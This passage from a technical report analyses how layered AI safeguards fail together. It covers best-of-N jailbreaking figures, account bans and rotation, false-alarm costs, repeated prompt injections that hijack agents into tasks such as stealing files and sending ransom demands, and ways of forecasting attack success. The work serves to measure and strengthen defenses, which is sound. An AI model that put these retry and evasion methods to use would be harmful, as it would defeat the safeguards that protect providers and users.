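The covariance is zero if the layers fail independently. Otherwise it equals ρ × √[q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)], where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are independent and 4.6% if the correlation is 0.4. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, they together miss 10%, so the second layer adds no protection.

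Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams do not guarantee separate failures. They assigned each input a difficulty, the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over inputs, this gives

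chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The programs therefore fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Variance in difficulty raises joint failures because the failures concentrate on the same inputs. The variance of θ between goals lowers ASR@2 for the same reason, since the successes concentrate on the same goals.

Suppose a fifth of hostile inputs are hard, and each of two layers misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all hostile inputs. Together they miss 5%, five times the 1% expected from multiplying their miss rates, even though the layers decide independently on each hard input.

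In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a trusted program. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

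Students at different universities had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and did not show that redundancy was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can improve reliability even if they are not independent.

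Reliability engineers also use common-cause models. In the simplest, a share c of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components, and the rest are independent. Two layers that each miss a share q then both miss

c × q + [(1 − c) × q]²

With c at 10% and two layers that each miss 10% of inputs, the joint miss rate is 1.8%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. If each layer misses only 1%, the joint rate is 0.108% instead of 0.01%, about eleven times as high. As individual layers improve, shared failures account for a larger fraction of what gets through.

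### Measurements on AI safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures among safeguards that screen an agent's actions before they run. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were language models used as guard classifiers.

Two of the classifiers each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 of 560. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of these two classifiers both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pairs of classifiers from different vendors did little better than pairs from the same vendor.

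A safeguard's own score was a poor predictor of how much it would add to the other safeguards. Yang's extra rule pack for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but any three of the classifiers together already stopped every harmful action that the pack newly caught. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related danger in conventional software, where debugging improves each version but may make the versions less diverse.

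The result does not support adding rules in general. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they had not been written for. Yang's statistical tests detected no correlation between the rules and classifiers, but did not establish that they were independent. Most importantly, nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on getting past the classifier.

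*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used attackers who adapted to each defense. It separates three questions that can be confused when people say "the layers fail together": whether attackers can achieve the same goals against each layer separately, whether the same prompt gets past both layers, and how often attackers beat the assembled stack. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, attackers may be able to achieve a goal against each layer using different prompts, even if no single prompt gets past both.

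In one experiment, attackers succeeded on 57% of goals against a stack of six safeguards, compared with 65% against the strongest safeguard alone. When the safeguards were tested separately, all six failed on the same 47% of goals. A buyer using those results would have predicted that stacking them would cut the attackers' success rate by 18 percentage points, but the actual reduction was 8 points.

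Some of that shortfall may be due to luck in the attackers' search. Each run against the undefended model succeeded on about 74% of goals, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. By the covariance formula, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of goals, even with no safeguard present. Requiring success in several separate runs therefore makes any stack look stronger than it is, which is a good reason to attack the assembled stack directly.

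The safeguards protected old, small models, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But the experiment does show that the q in these formulas can vary widely with the type of attack. A guard classifier let through 3% of goals under one type of attack and 19% under another with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Retry limits as a race

A provider can also ban accounts that keep sending hostile requests. Each attempt then starts a small race between a breach and a ban. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. If the attempt fails and no ban follows, the attacker is back where he started. The chance P that an account succeeds before it is banned therefore satisfies

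P = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × P

which gives

P = p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If, for illustration, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d), an account lasts about 20 attempts on average and has about a 2% chance of succeeding before it is banned. Without bans, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed.

An attacker with 100 accounts, however, has about an 86% chance of at least one success. Bans don't change the success rate of an individual attempt in this model, so the attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but those attempts now use up about 51 accounts. Doubling d to 10% roughly doubles the number of accounts needed and lowers the chance of at least one success with 100 accounts to 63%.

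The protection a ban gives therefore depends on the price of an account. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) quotes underground prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account. If an AI service required only an email address, 51 accounts would cost at most about $1.50. If each account needed a verified identity that cost $50 to fake, the same attack would cost about $2,550.

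*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that attackers may rotate between accounts, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make this harder. Rapid switching may also create patterns that the provider can detect. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much time bans take from attackers. One team attacks the safeguards without being banned, but loses time whenever a ban would have occurred. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

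Bans fail in other ways that the formula leaves out:

- A slow ban gives each account more attempts. If bans take effect overnight and an account can make 1,000 attempts in a day, its chance of success is 63%, not 2%.
- Attackers may pool what they learn, so that p rises from one account to the next. Once they have a universal attack they stop failing, and a ban that depends on failed attempts no longer threatens them.
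- Attackers can also practice on another model, where the provider cannot see them, and bring over only the attacks that work.
- In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have no account at all, because the account that reads the hostile text belongs to the victim.

### The price of strictness

Stricter detection would raise d and lower the number of breaches, but it would also flag more honest users. Suppose the service with a million inputs a day, 1,000 of them hostile, uses a detector that catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Then

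correct flags = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

Only 990 of the 5,985 flags, about one in six, are right. The detector is accurate on each kind of input, but honest inputs outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1. If only 100 of the million inputs were hostile, about one flag in 51 would be right.

These errors limit how freely a provider can ban accounts. If each flag comes from a different account, banning one flagged account in twenty without further checks removes about 50 hostile accounts and 250 honest ones a day. Banning every flagged account removes nearly 5,000 honest ones a day. Human reviewers could separate hostile accounts from honest ones, but at five minutes a flag, this would take them about 500 hours a day.

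Suppose the service tightens its detector to catch 99.9% of hostile inputs, and its false alarm rate rises to 2%. Expected breaches fall from ten a day to one, but the service gets 14,985 more false alarms a day, or 1,665 for each breach prevented. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a breach could help someone build a weapon, but unreasonable if a breach costs a shop $20.

Extra layers also add false alarms, because honest inputs, like hostile ones, must get past every layer. Two layers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of honest inputs, independently, produce about 9,965 false alarms a day, compared with 4,995 for one layer. The total is lower if the layers' errors are correlated, because they then flag many of the same honest inputs.

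That benefit can disappear when the layers run together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's answer, which affects what the others do. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless prompts, from a set designed to test for excessive refusals.

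## Experiments in which attackers retry at random

The formulas above take each attempt's chance of success as given. An experimenter can measure how those chances combine by having a program pursue the same goal repeatedly, changing the input at random without learning from its failures. Such an attacker is weaker than a person who thinks about why an attempt failed, but its attempts are nearly independent, as the formulas assume.

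*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment, which tested models that newer ones have since replaced. A best-of-N attack sends N random variants of one request and needs only one to succeed. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one up to 10,000 times with random changes to spelling and capitalization, stopping once an automated judge flagged an answer as harmful. People then reviewed the flagged answers. An answer counted as a success if it gave any information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

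When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each of the 159 requests once, unchanged, one succeeded (0.6%). With up to 100 random variants of each request, 41% succeeded, and with up to 10,000, 78% did. The table gives these rates for three models and the cost of each run, including the judge.

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% ($9) | 41% ($14) | 11% ($34) |
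| 1,000 | 74% ($87) | 63% ($135) | 30% ($343) |
| 10,000 | 89% ($866) | 78% ($1,352) | 50% ($3,428) |

These figures show that some requests were harder than others. If all 159 had been equally hard for Claude, a success rate of 41% within 100 attempts would have implied 99.5% within 1,000, but the measured rate was 63%. Extra attempts therefore bring an attacker diminishing returns. On GPT-4o, increasing the attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the success rate by 14 percentage points.

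The number of attempts an attacker needed depended in large part on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, and rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Separate runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so changing the model altered the ranking only a little more than repeating the run did. If a company replaces one model with another, attackers will therefore probably find many of the same requests easy. Rankings for a model with circuit breaking, a defense that interrupts harmful answers from inside the model, correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. Attacks on that model still succeeded for 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for a similar model without the defense.

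These rates were measured under conditions that favored the attacker. The experimenters switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same, and no provider banned them partway through. If each failed attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban, as in the earlier example, an attacker would need hundreds of accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues also report success against OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, in the version of the paper they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

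### Retrying without changing anything

Retries could work because the attacker's random changes happen to produce a text that the model handles badly, or because the model answers the same text differently each time. Developers control the randomness of the model's answers with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next word, and at temperature 1 it picks words at random in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated.

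To separate the effect of random changes from that of repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. At temperature 1, this worked on some requests, but random changes raised the success rate to about 3.5 times the control's on two of the three main models and 22 times on the third. The paper identifies the third model as GPT-4o. However, the success rates printed beside these factors match the paper's cost table only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are swapped, so the factor of 22 probably belongs to Claude. If so, 500 unchanged repeats succeeded on roughly 3% of requests for Claude, 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19% for GPT-4o.

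At temperature 0, sending the unchanged request 500 times barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random changes to the request still worked. Compared with temperature 1, the success rate on text fell by less than one percentage point for Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing the randomness from a model's answers therefore stops an attacker who resends the same text on most of these models, but not one who varies it.

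Repeating a request unchanged can be enough to get a harmful answer from a weakly protected model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment that collected 100 answers to each unchanged request. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, according to the stricter of two judges.

### How well a lucky attempt works again

Defenders also need to know whether other people could reuse a successful input. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful input another 100 times and got harmful answers only about 20% of the time on average across text, images and audio. For text alone the average was about 30%, with 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the original successes therefore depended on chance variation in the model's answer as well as in the input.

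A rate of 20% is still far above that of a fresh attempt. If every successful text worked one time in five, an attacker who sent one ten times would have an 89% chance of success. The true average is lower because some texts are more reliable than others. But each text carried one specific request, and the experimenters found no pattern linking the random changes that worked to the content of the request. An attacker with a different goal would therefore gain little from someone else's successful text, which makes random retries less dangerous than a universal attack as defined in the previous section.

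Random variation can be combined with other attack methods. Many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long fixed passage in front of the request, succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. With random variation added, it succeeded on 74% within fewer than 300 attempts, while random variation alone needed 6,000 attempts to reach that rate. A defender who tests each method separately would greatly overestimate how many attempts an attacker needs.

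A random attacker can miss many requests on which a model is vulnerable. Against Gray Swan's Cygnet, a model with several undisclosed defenses, the standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests. The rate rose to 67% after the experimenters wrote extra instructions for the model to go with each request. In 90% of the answers that the judge marked harmful, Cygnet's defense cut the answer off only after the model had given harmful information.

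### Repeated injections against agents

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, examined the same question for an agent that reads hostile content. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. While doing an ordinary job for a user, the agent came across data with hidden instructions to do one of five other tasks. These ranged in severity from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

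On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, five attempts would have raised the success rate to 98.5%. The actual rate was still well below that after 25 attempts, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working however often CAISI repeated them. Repetition succeeded in a little over half of the 43% of cases where a single attempt failed. A test with one attempt per attack would have recorded those cases as successful defenses, even though they were mostly luck.

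CAISI reports that success rates for individual tasks also changed considerably with repetition. It argues for reporting each task separately, because a low rate on the file theft task may matter more than a high rate on the harmless email task.

### Newer models

Nobody has published an experiment as large as the 2024 one on the leading models of 2026, partly for practical reasons. Biroli ran his random-retry experiments on open models of moderate size. He writes that he lacked the computing resources to repeat them on frontier models, and that doing so would have violated the providers' terms of service.

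The closest evidence comes from experiments with fewer retries. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in long conversations with a simulated user, who in the hostile cases tried to lead the agent into a forbidden action. Running the tests five times instead of once raised the share of cases with at least one failure from 3% to 8% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 42% on the much older GPT-4o. If every run had the same independent chance of failure, five runs would have given 14% and 73%. The increases were smaller because failures on both models tended to recur in the same cases. This is not a pure test of random retries, since the simulated user adapts to the agent's replies within each conversation. Asif and colleagues also call their results preliminary.

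The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in 2025 that, on one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks, attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The textbook formula, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts but overestimates the rate for 100 attempts at 99%.

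For Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen, which is closer to the formula's 5.8% for fifteen. Some goals may still be harder than others, because when success is this rare, fifteen attempts produce too few repeated successes to reveal how unequal the goals are. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at 1,000 attempts. The fifteen-attempt rate also depends on the test, presumably because the attacks or settings differ. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within fifteen attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

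### Two defenses that lose about the same number of goals

The earlier example from Zhang and colleagues shows most clearly that a per-attempt score can mislead. It compares two defenses for Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. SAGE, a self-check that prompts the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, but attackers still achieved 12 of 100 goals. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier that screens requests, stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but attackers achieved 10 goals.

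The textbook formula's prediction of 99 lost goals for the guard was far too high because the successful attempts were concentrated on a few goals. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 444 succeeded against the guard, but on only 10 goals, or about 44 per goal. About 23 succeeded against the self-check, spread over 12 goals, or about two per goal.

The attack used the same text for every attempt at a given goal, and a guard nearly always gives the same verdict on the same text. In a parallel test with the guard in front of another model, the guard passed the text all 100 times for 10 of the goals, never for 86, and some of the time for the other four. For most goals, then, later attempts got the same verdict from the guard as the first.

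The count of 12 lost goals depends heavily on chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an earlier version of the self-check test with a different random seed and on different hardware, the per-attempt success rate changed little, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of goals lost fell from 15 to 8. They conclude that the sample is too small to tell whether a defense that loses 12 goals is worse than one that loses 10. But it is large enough to show that a twentyfold difference in successful attempts did not produce a comparable difference in goals protected.

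A third defense, SemanticSmooth, had the opposite weakness. It rewords each request several times and takes a vote on the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33%, which would look worthwhile in a single-attempt test. But with up to 100 attempts per goal, attackers still achieved 93 goals, compared with 95 without the defense. Lowering the chance of success from a half to a third delays a persistent attacker by about one attempt. The defense did better on Gemma 2, where it reduced the number of goals achieved from 97 to 54. On both models, however, the test setup gave it an advantage by letting its internal judge see the original request in plain form.

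Not every goal in these counts represents a serious harm. In an earlier round on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded against the self-check for 67 goals within 100 attempts. Counting only goals for which at least one answer gave specific, usable instructions reduces that number to 24. For Gemma 2, the stricter count reduces the number from 15 to one.

### Why a sampled verdict can be retried

The self-check has a weakness that the guard lacks. The model generates its assessment of the request and its answer as one continuous text, choosing words at random, so whether it refuses can change with each attempt. Even if it reaches the right verdict 99 times in 100, an attacker can retry until it makes a mistake.

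To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests at temperature 0. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, a defense that asks a separate model much the same question and always runs that model at temperature 0. The table gives the number of goals lost, out of 100, within 100 attempts at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

| Protected model | No defense | SAGE (verdict sampled) | SelfDefend (verdict fixed) |
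|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without a defense, removing the randomness by setting the temperature to 0 cut the number of goals attackers achieved by 12% to 24%, because they could no longer get a different answer by resending the same prompt. The reduction was 44% to 100% with SAGE and 17% to 38% with SelfDefend. On the three smaller models, most of the attackers' gain from retrying against SAGE came from randomness. At temperature 0, SAGE defended Gemma and Qwen better than SelfDefend did, so it was not especially bad at judging requests.

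Changing the protected model's temperature cannot affect another model's verdict, so one could object that the result is true by definition. Zhang and colleagues answer that the design of the defense does not predict the size of the effect. The additional drop with SAGE was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the drop without any defense. However, temperature may also change how likely a model is to comply, and comparing with the undefended model only partly corrects for this. On the largest model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could also be due to chance.

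The practical advice is to screen requests in a separate step whose verdict on a given text does not vary. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much this would add to delay, computing or refusals of honest requests. A fixed verdict also protects only against an attacker who resends the same text. On Llama 3.1 8B, varying the wording raised the number of goals attackers achieved against the guard from 13 to 57. Against SAGE, the number rose from 67 to 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The two defenses have complementary strengths, which is an argument for using both, but nobody has yet tested the combination against varied wording, which beat each of them separately.

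### When a hundred attempts are really one

A flaw in some of their earlier tests led Zhang and colleagues to warn that attempts must genuinely differ. The attack produced one fixed text per goal, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers differed only through small numerical variations in how the server processed batches of requests.

Every stored answer really came from the model, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the answers. The team found it while preparing a larger run, when they counted the different texts the attack had sent for each goal and found only one. An audit of 95 stored tests found the same flaw wherever the attack text was fixed. The per-attempt success rates from those tests were still valid, but the supposed ASR@100 was little more than an ASR@1, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the defense had withstood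 100 attempts.

They raised the temperature to 1, reran all the tests and proposed a simple check for others to use. For each goal, the number of distinct answers is divided by the number of attempts, and the check is the median of these ratios over all goals. A value near 1 indicates that the attempts differed. In the main tests after the repair, the value was between 0.97 and 1.00.

A low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a flaw. A guard typically returns a standard refusal when it blocks an attempt, so a very effective guard produces thousands of identical answers even when every attempt was different. The team therefore recommends issuing a warning instead of automatically rejecting the test.

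Trying many different texts does not guarantee the attacker as many new chances, because a change helps only if it affects something the particular guard responds to. Zhang and colleagues compared random spelling changes with rewordings of the same requests, each of which gave a median of 100 distinct texts per goal. One guard let through at least one misspelled text for 93 goals and at least one reworded text for 67. Another guard let through at least one misspelled text for 53 goals and at least one reworded text for 86.

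The team tried to defend against superficial variation with a filter that standardized capital letters, special characters and spacing. They hoped it would reduce 100 variants to one, but all 100 remained distinct because the filter left scrambled spellings unchanged.

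## Tests of forecasting large attacks from small samples

The formulas in the earlier sections start from θ, the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. Testers never observe θ. They count the successes for each goal, often from 100 attempts or fewer, and must estimate from those counts what an attacker with 1,000 or 10,000 attempts would achieve.

### Three ways to estimate ASR@N

If N is no larger than the number of attempts in the test, counting is enough. Suppose c of n attempts at a goal succeeded, and pick N of the n attempts at random. The chance that all of them are failures is the number of ways to choose N of the failures, divided by the number of ways to choose N of all the attempts. So

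estimated chance of a breach in N attempts = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N things from n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for N = 10 is 19.1%. Averaging these estimates over all goals gives ASR@N. If attempts are independent, every group of N is a fair sample of what an attacker with N attempts would get, so the estimate is right on average whatever the distribution of θ. This combinatorial estimator comes from 2021 research on models that write code, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

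A single test with n attempts per goal gives ASR@N for every N up to n, so it can distinguish systems that have the same ASR@n. In an early round of tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers broke 22 of 100 goals within 100 attempts on both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each protected by the SAGE self-check. The same attempts gave an ASR@10 of 12.8% for Llama and 9.9% for Qwen, because attempts at the broken goals succeeded more often on Llama.

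The combinatorial estimator can't go beyond n, because a sample of 100 attempts has no subsets of 1,000. The simplest way to go further is the plug-in estimator, which treats each observed rate c/n as the true θ and averages 1 − (1 − c/n)^N over the goals. The bias described earlier then becomes severe. A goal with no observed success gets a rate of zero, so the forecast can never exceed the share of goals that fell during the test. If N is at least ten times n, a goal with even one success counts as almost certain to fall, and the forecast is nearly the same as the ASR@n already measured. In the earlier Beta population with an average θ of 1%, a plug-in forecast from 100 attempts would put ASR@1,000 at about 21.7% on average, compared with a true value of 37.3%.

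Feng and colleagues propose an anchored estimator instead. The tester counts the successes for each goal and finds the α and β of the Beta distribution that make those counts most likely. The measured ASR@n then serves as an anchor, from which the unbroken share shrinks along the power law:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The constant that involves β cancels because it appears on both sides. A goal with no successes enters the fit as n failures, so the fit does not treat the goal as safe. In the Beta population, 78.3% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 10^(−0.1) gives a forecast of 62.2% unbroken and 37.8% broken, close to the true 37.3% broken.

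In simulations with 159 goals, fitting α and β to 50 attempts per goal worked almost as well as fitting them to 1,000. Beyond 50 attempts, a tester learns more by adding goals than by adding attempts, because the variance of both estimates is inversely proportional to the number of goals. Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the forecast, but it accounts only for error in α and treats ASR@n as exact. This omission matters if the forecast is meant to cover goals outside the test set.

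### Tenfold forecasts

In their 2024 best-of-N experiments, Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law in −log(ASR@N) to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues started from a tenth as much data. They ran three attacks on two models with 159 HarmBench requests and scored the results with two judges, which gave twelve forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per goal. The anchored forecasts missed by 1.66 points on average and the plug-in forecasts by 12.04. (The paper's text also gives 1.25 and 1.8 for what appears to be the same anchored average, but 1.66 is the mean of the twelve errors in its results table.) These are the six results for one of the judges, a general-purpose language model:

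| Attack | Model | Actual ASR@1,000 | Plug-in forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random changes to letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Machine-written suffixes | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Machine-written suffixes | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Machine-written rewordings | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
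| Machine-written rewordings | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

The top row shows the largest error among the twelve anchored forecasts. The plug-in forecast is nearly equal to ASR@100, so about 33% of goals were still unbroken after 100 attempts. The anchored forecast implies a fitted α of about 0.28, which would leave 17.5% unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but only 11.4% were.

Nine of the twelve anchored forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a defender because it understates the risk. The twelve forecasts share the same goals and models, so these misses are weaker evidence of a bias than nine independent ones would be. But low forecasts are expected if the exponent rises with N, as Biroli argues.

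An error in percentage points can also look small when attacks have succeeded on nearly every goal. In one forecast with the other judge, the anchored method predicted a success rate of 99.71%, and the actual rate was 99.97%. The error is about a quarter of a point, but the share of goals on which attacks failed was 0.03%, about a tenth of the predicted 0.29%. The error is serious if those remaining goals are the ones the developer cares about most.

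The method still worked when Feng and colleagues gave it less data. From ten attempts per goal, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% for one combination. The actual figure was 93.3%, and the plug-in forecast was 70.6%. Cutting the number of goals from 159 to 40 raised the average error of the thousand-attempt forecasts from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Errors also rose when the number of attempts varied from goal to goal, as it would in a company's logs.

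The formula can be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given attack success rate (ASR). In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per goal to forecast when ASR would reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts were easy because the actual number was never more than about two and a half times the sample size.

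A more serious limitation is that attackers eventually achieved at least 72% of the goals in each of the twelve main combinations. A developer with a good defense might find that attackers achieve only 2 goals out of 100 in its test, and it would have to estimate α from those 2 and the 98 they didn't achieve. These tests don't show how well the anchored method works in that case.

### A hundredfold forecast

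Biroli used his log-normal model to forecast the results of 10,000 random variants per goal from the results of 100. He checked the forecasts against full attacks on two of his five language models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Such an attack achieves most goals long before it ends, so he measured error as the ratio of the forecast to the actual share of goals not yet achieved, on a logarithmic scale.

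His forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both models. A Beta distribution fitted to the same 100 variants was off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. A plain power law did much worse in one case, by a factor of about 20. On the smaller model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts differed in accuracy only beyond about 300 variants. The choice of distribution therefore seems to matter little for a modest extrapolation but a good deal for a hundredfold one.

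However, Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per goal, to predict an attack that needed only 10,000. His result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show how well a tester could forecast from 100 answers per goal.

Biroli's results also depend heavily on how he treats unbroken goals. The first version of his paper dropped goals with too few successes to fit individually, which made the typical goal on Llama 3.1 8B look twice as easy to break as it does when every goal is counted. He now keeps each unbroken goal as a censored observation, meaning that its difficulty is known only to exceed some level. On the larger Qwen model, 43 of 400 goals survived all 10,000 attempts when he counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed. Keeping the hard goals in the fit reduced the average error there from a factor of 1.7 to 1.05.

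Developers also need forecasts for untested goals. Biroli fitted his model to a random half of the 400 goals and predicted the other half. With the stricter labels, his predictions were off by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta distribution. With the lenient judge on the smaller model, his average error was a factor of almost 3, because one or two hard goals determined the end of each curve.

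He also tried a different set of 200 requests, fitting the distributions on 50 variants and forecasting 1,950. Under the stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the requests were never broken, depending on the label, and all three distributions predicted that share to within about 10%. The log-normal's advantage therefore came mostly from attacks that break nearly every request.

### A fit that missed its own data

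Zhang and colleagues tried to extrapolate their results for the SAGE self-check from 100 attempts to 1,000. They fitted a Beta distribution plus a share of goals that attackers never achieve. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen and Gemma, the curves predicted attack success rates of 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4% after 1,000 attempts. But attackers had already achieved 67%, 22% and 15% of the goals within 100 attempts. At 100 attempts, the curves gave only 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, so they underestimated even the data they were fitted to.

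Zhang and colleagues explain that a single Beta distribution could not match their results, because attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals and only rarely for a long tail of others. They drew no conclusion about attacks with more than 100 attempts, which seems right.

This failure is weaker evidence against the anchored estimator than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues chose parameters to match summary statistics such as the average (the method of moments), whereas Feng and colleagues maximize the likelihood of all the counts. An anchored curve also passes through the measured ASR@n by construction, but this can hide a bad fit because the curve starts in the right place even if its exponent is wrong. Before extrapolating, a tester should compare the curve implied by the fitted α and β with the combinatorial estimates at N = 1, 10 and 100. Zhang and colleagues caught their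 problem with a similar check.

### When nothing has succeeded

None of these estimators helps if every attempt at every goal failed. The best fit is then a population in which θ is zero for every goal, and the forecast is zero for any N. A tester can still give an upper bound.

Suppose each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, since a clean test would be even less likely at any higher rate. Taking logarithms,

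n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 720 attempts without a breach, the breach rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, another 720 attempts would produce at least one breach 95% of the time. A test with no breaches therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

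The rule also assumes that all 720 attempts are independent. Suppose they were really 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the scenario alone determines the outcome, the repeat runs add no evidence, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4%. For example, if 4% of all the scenarios an attacker could set up always lead to a breach and the others never do, a tester who picks 72 at random has about a 5% chance of missing every dangerous one, however many times each is run.

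Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the variance factor from the discussion of attack volume gives a rough conversion:

effective number of runs = 720 / (1 + 9 × ρ)

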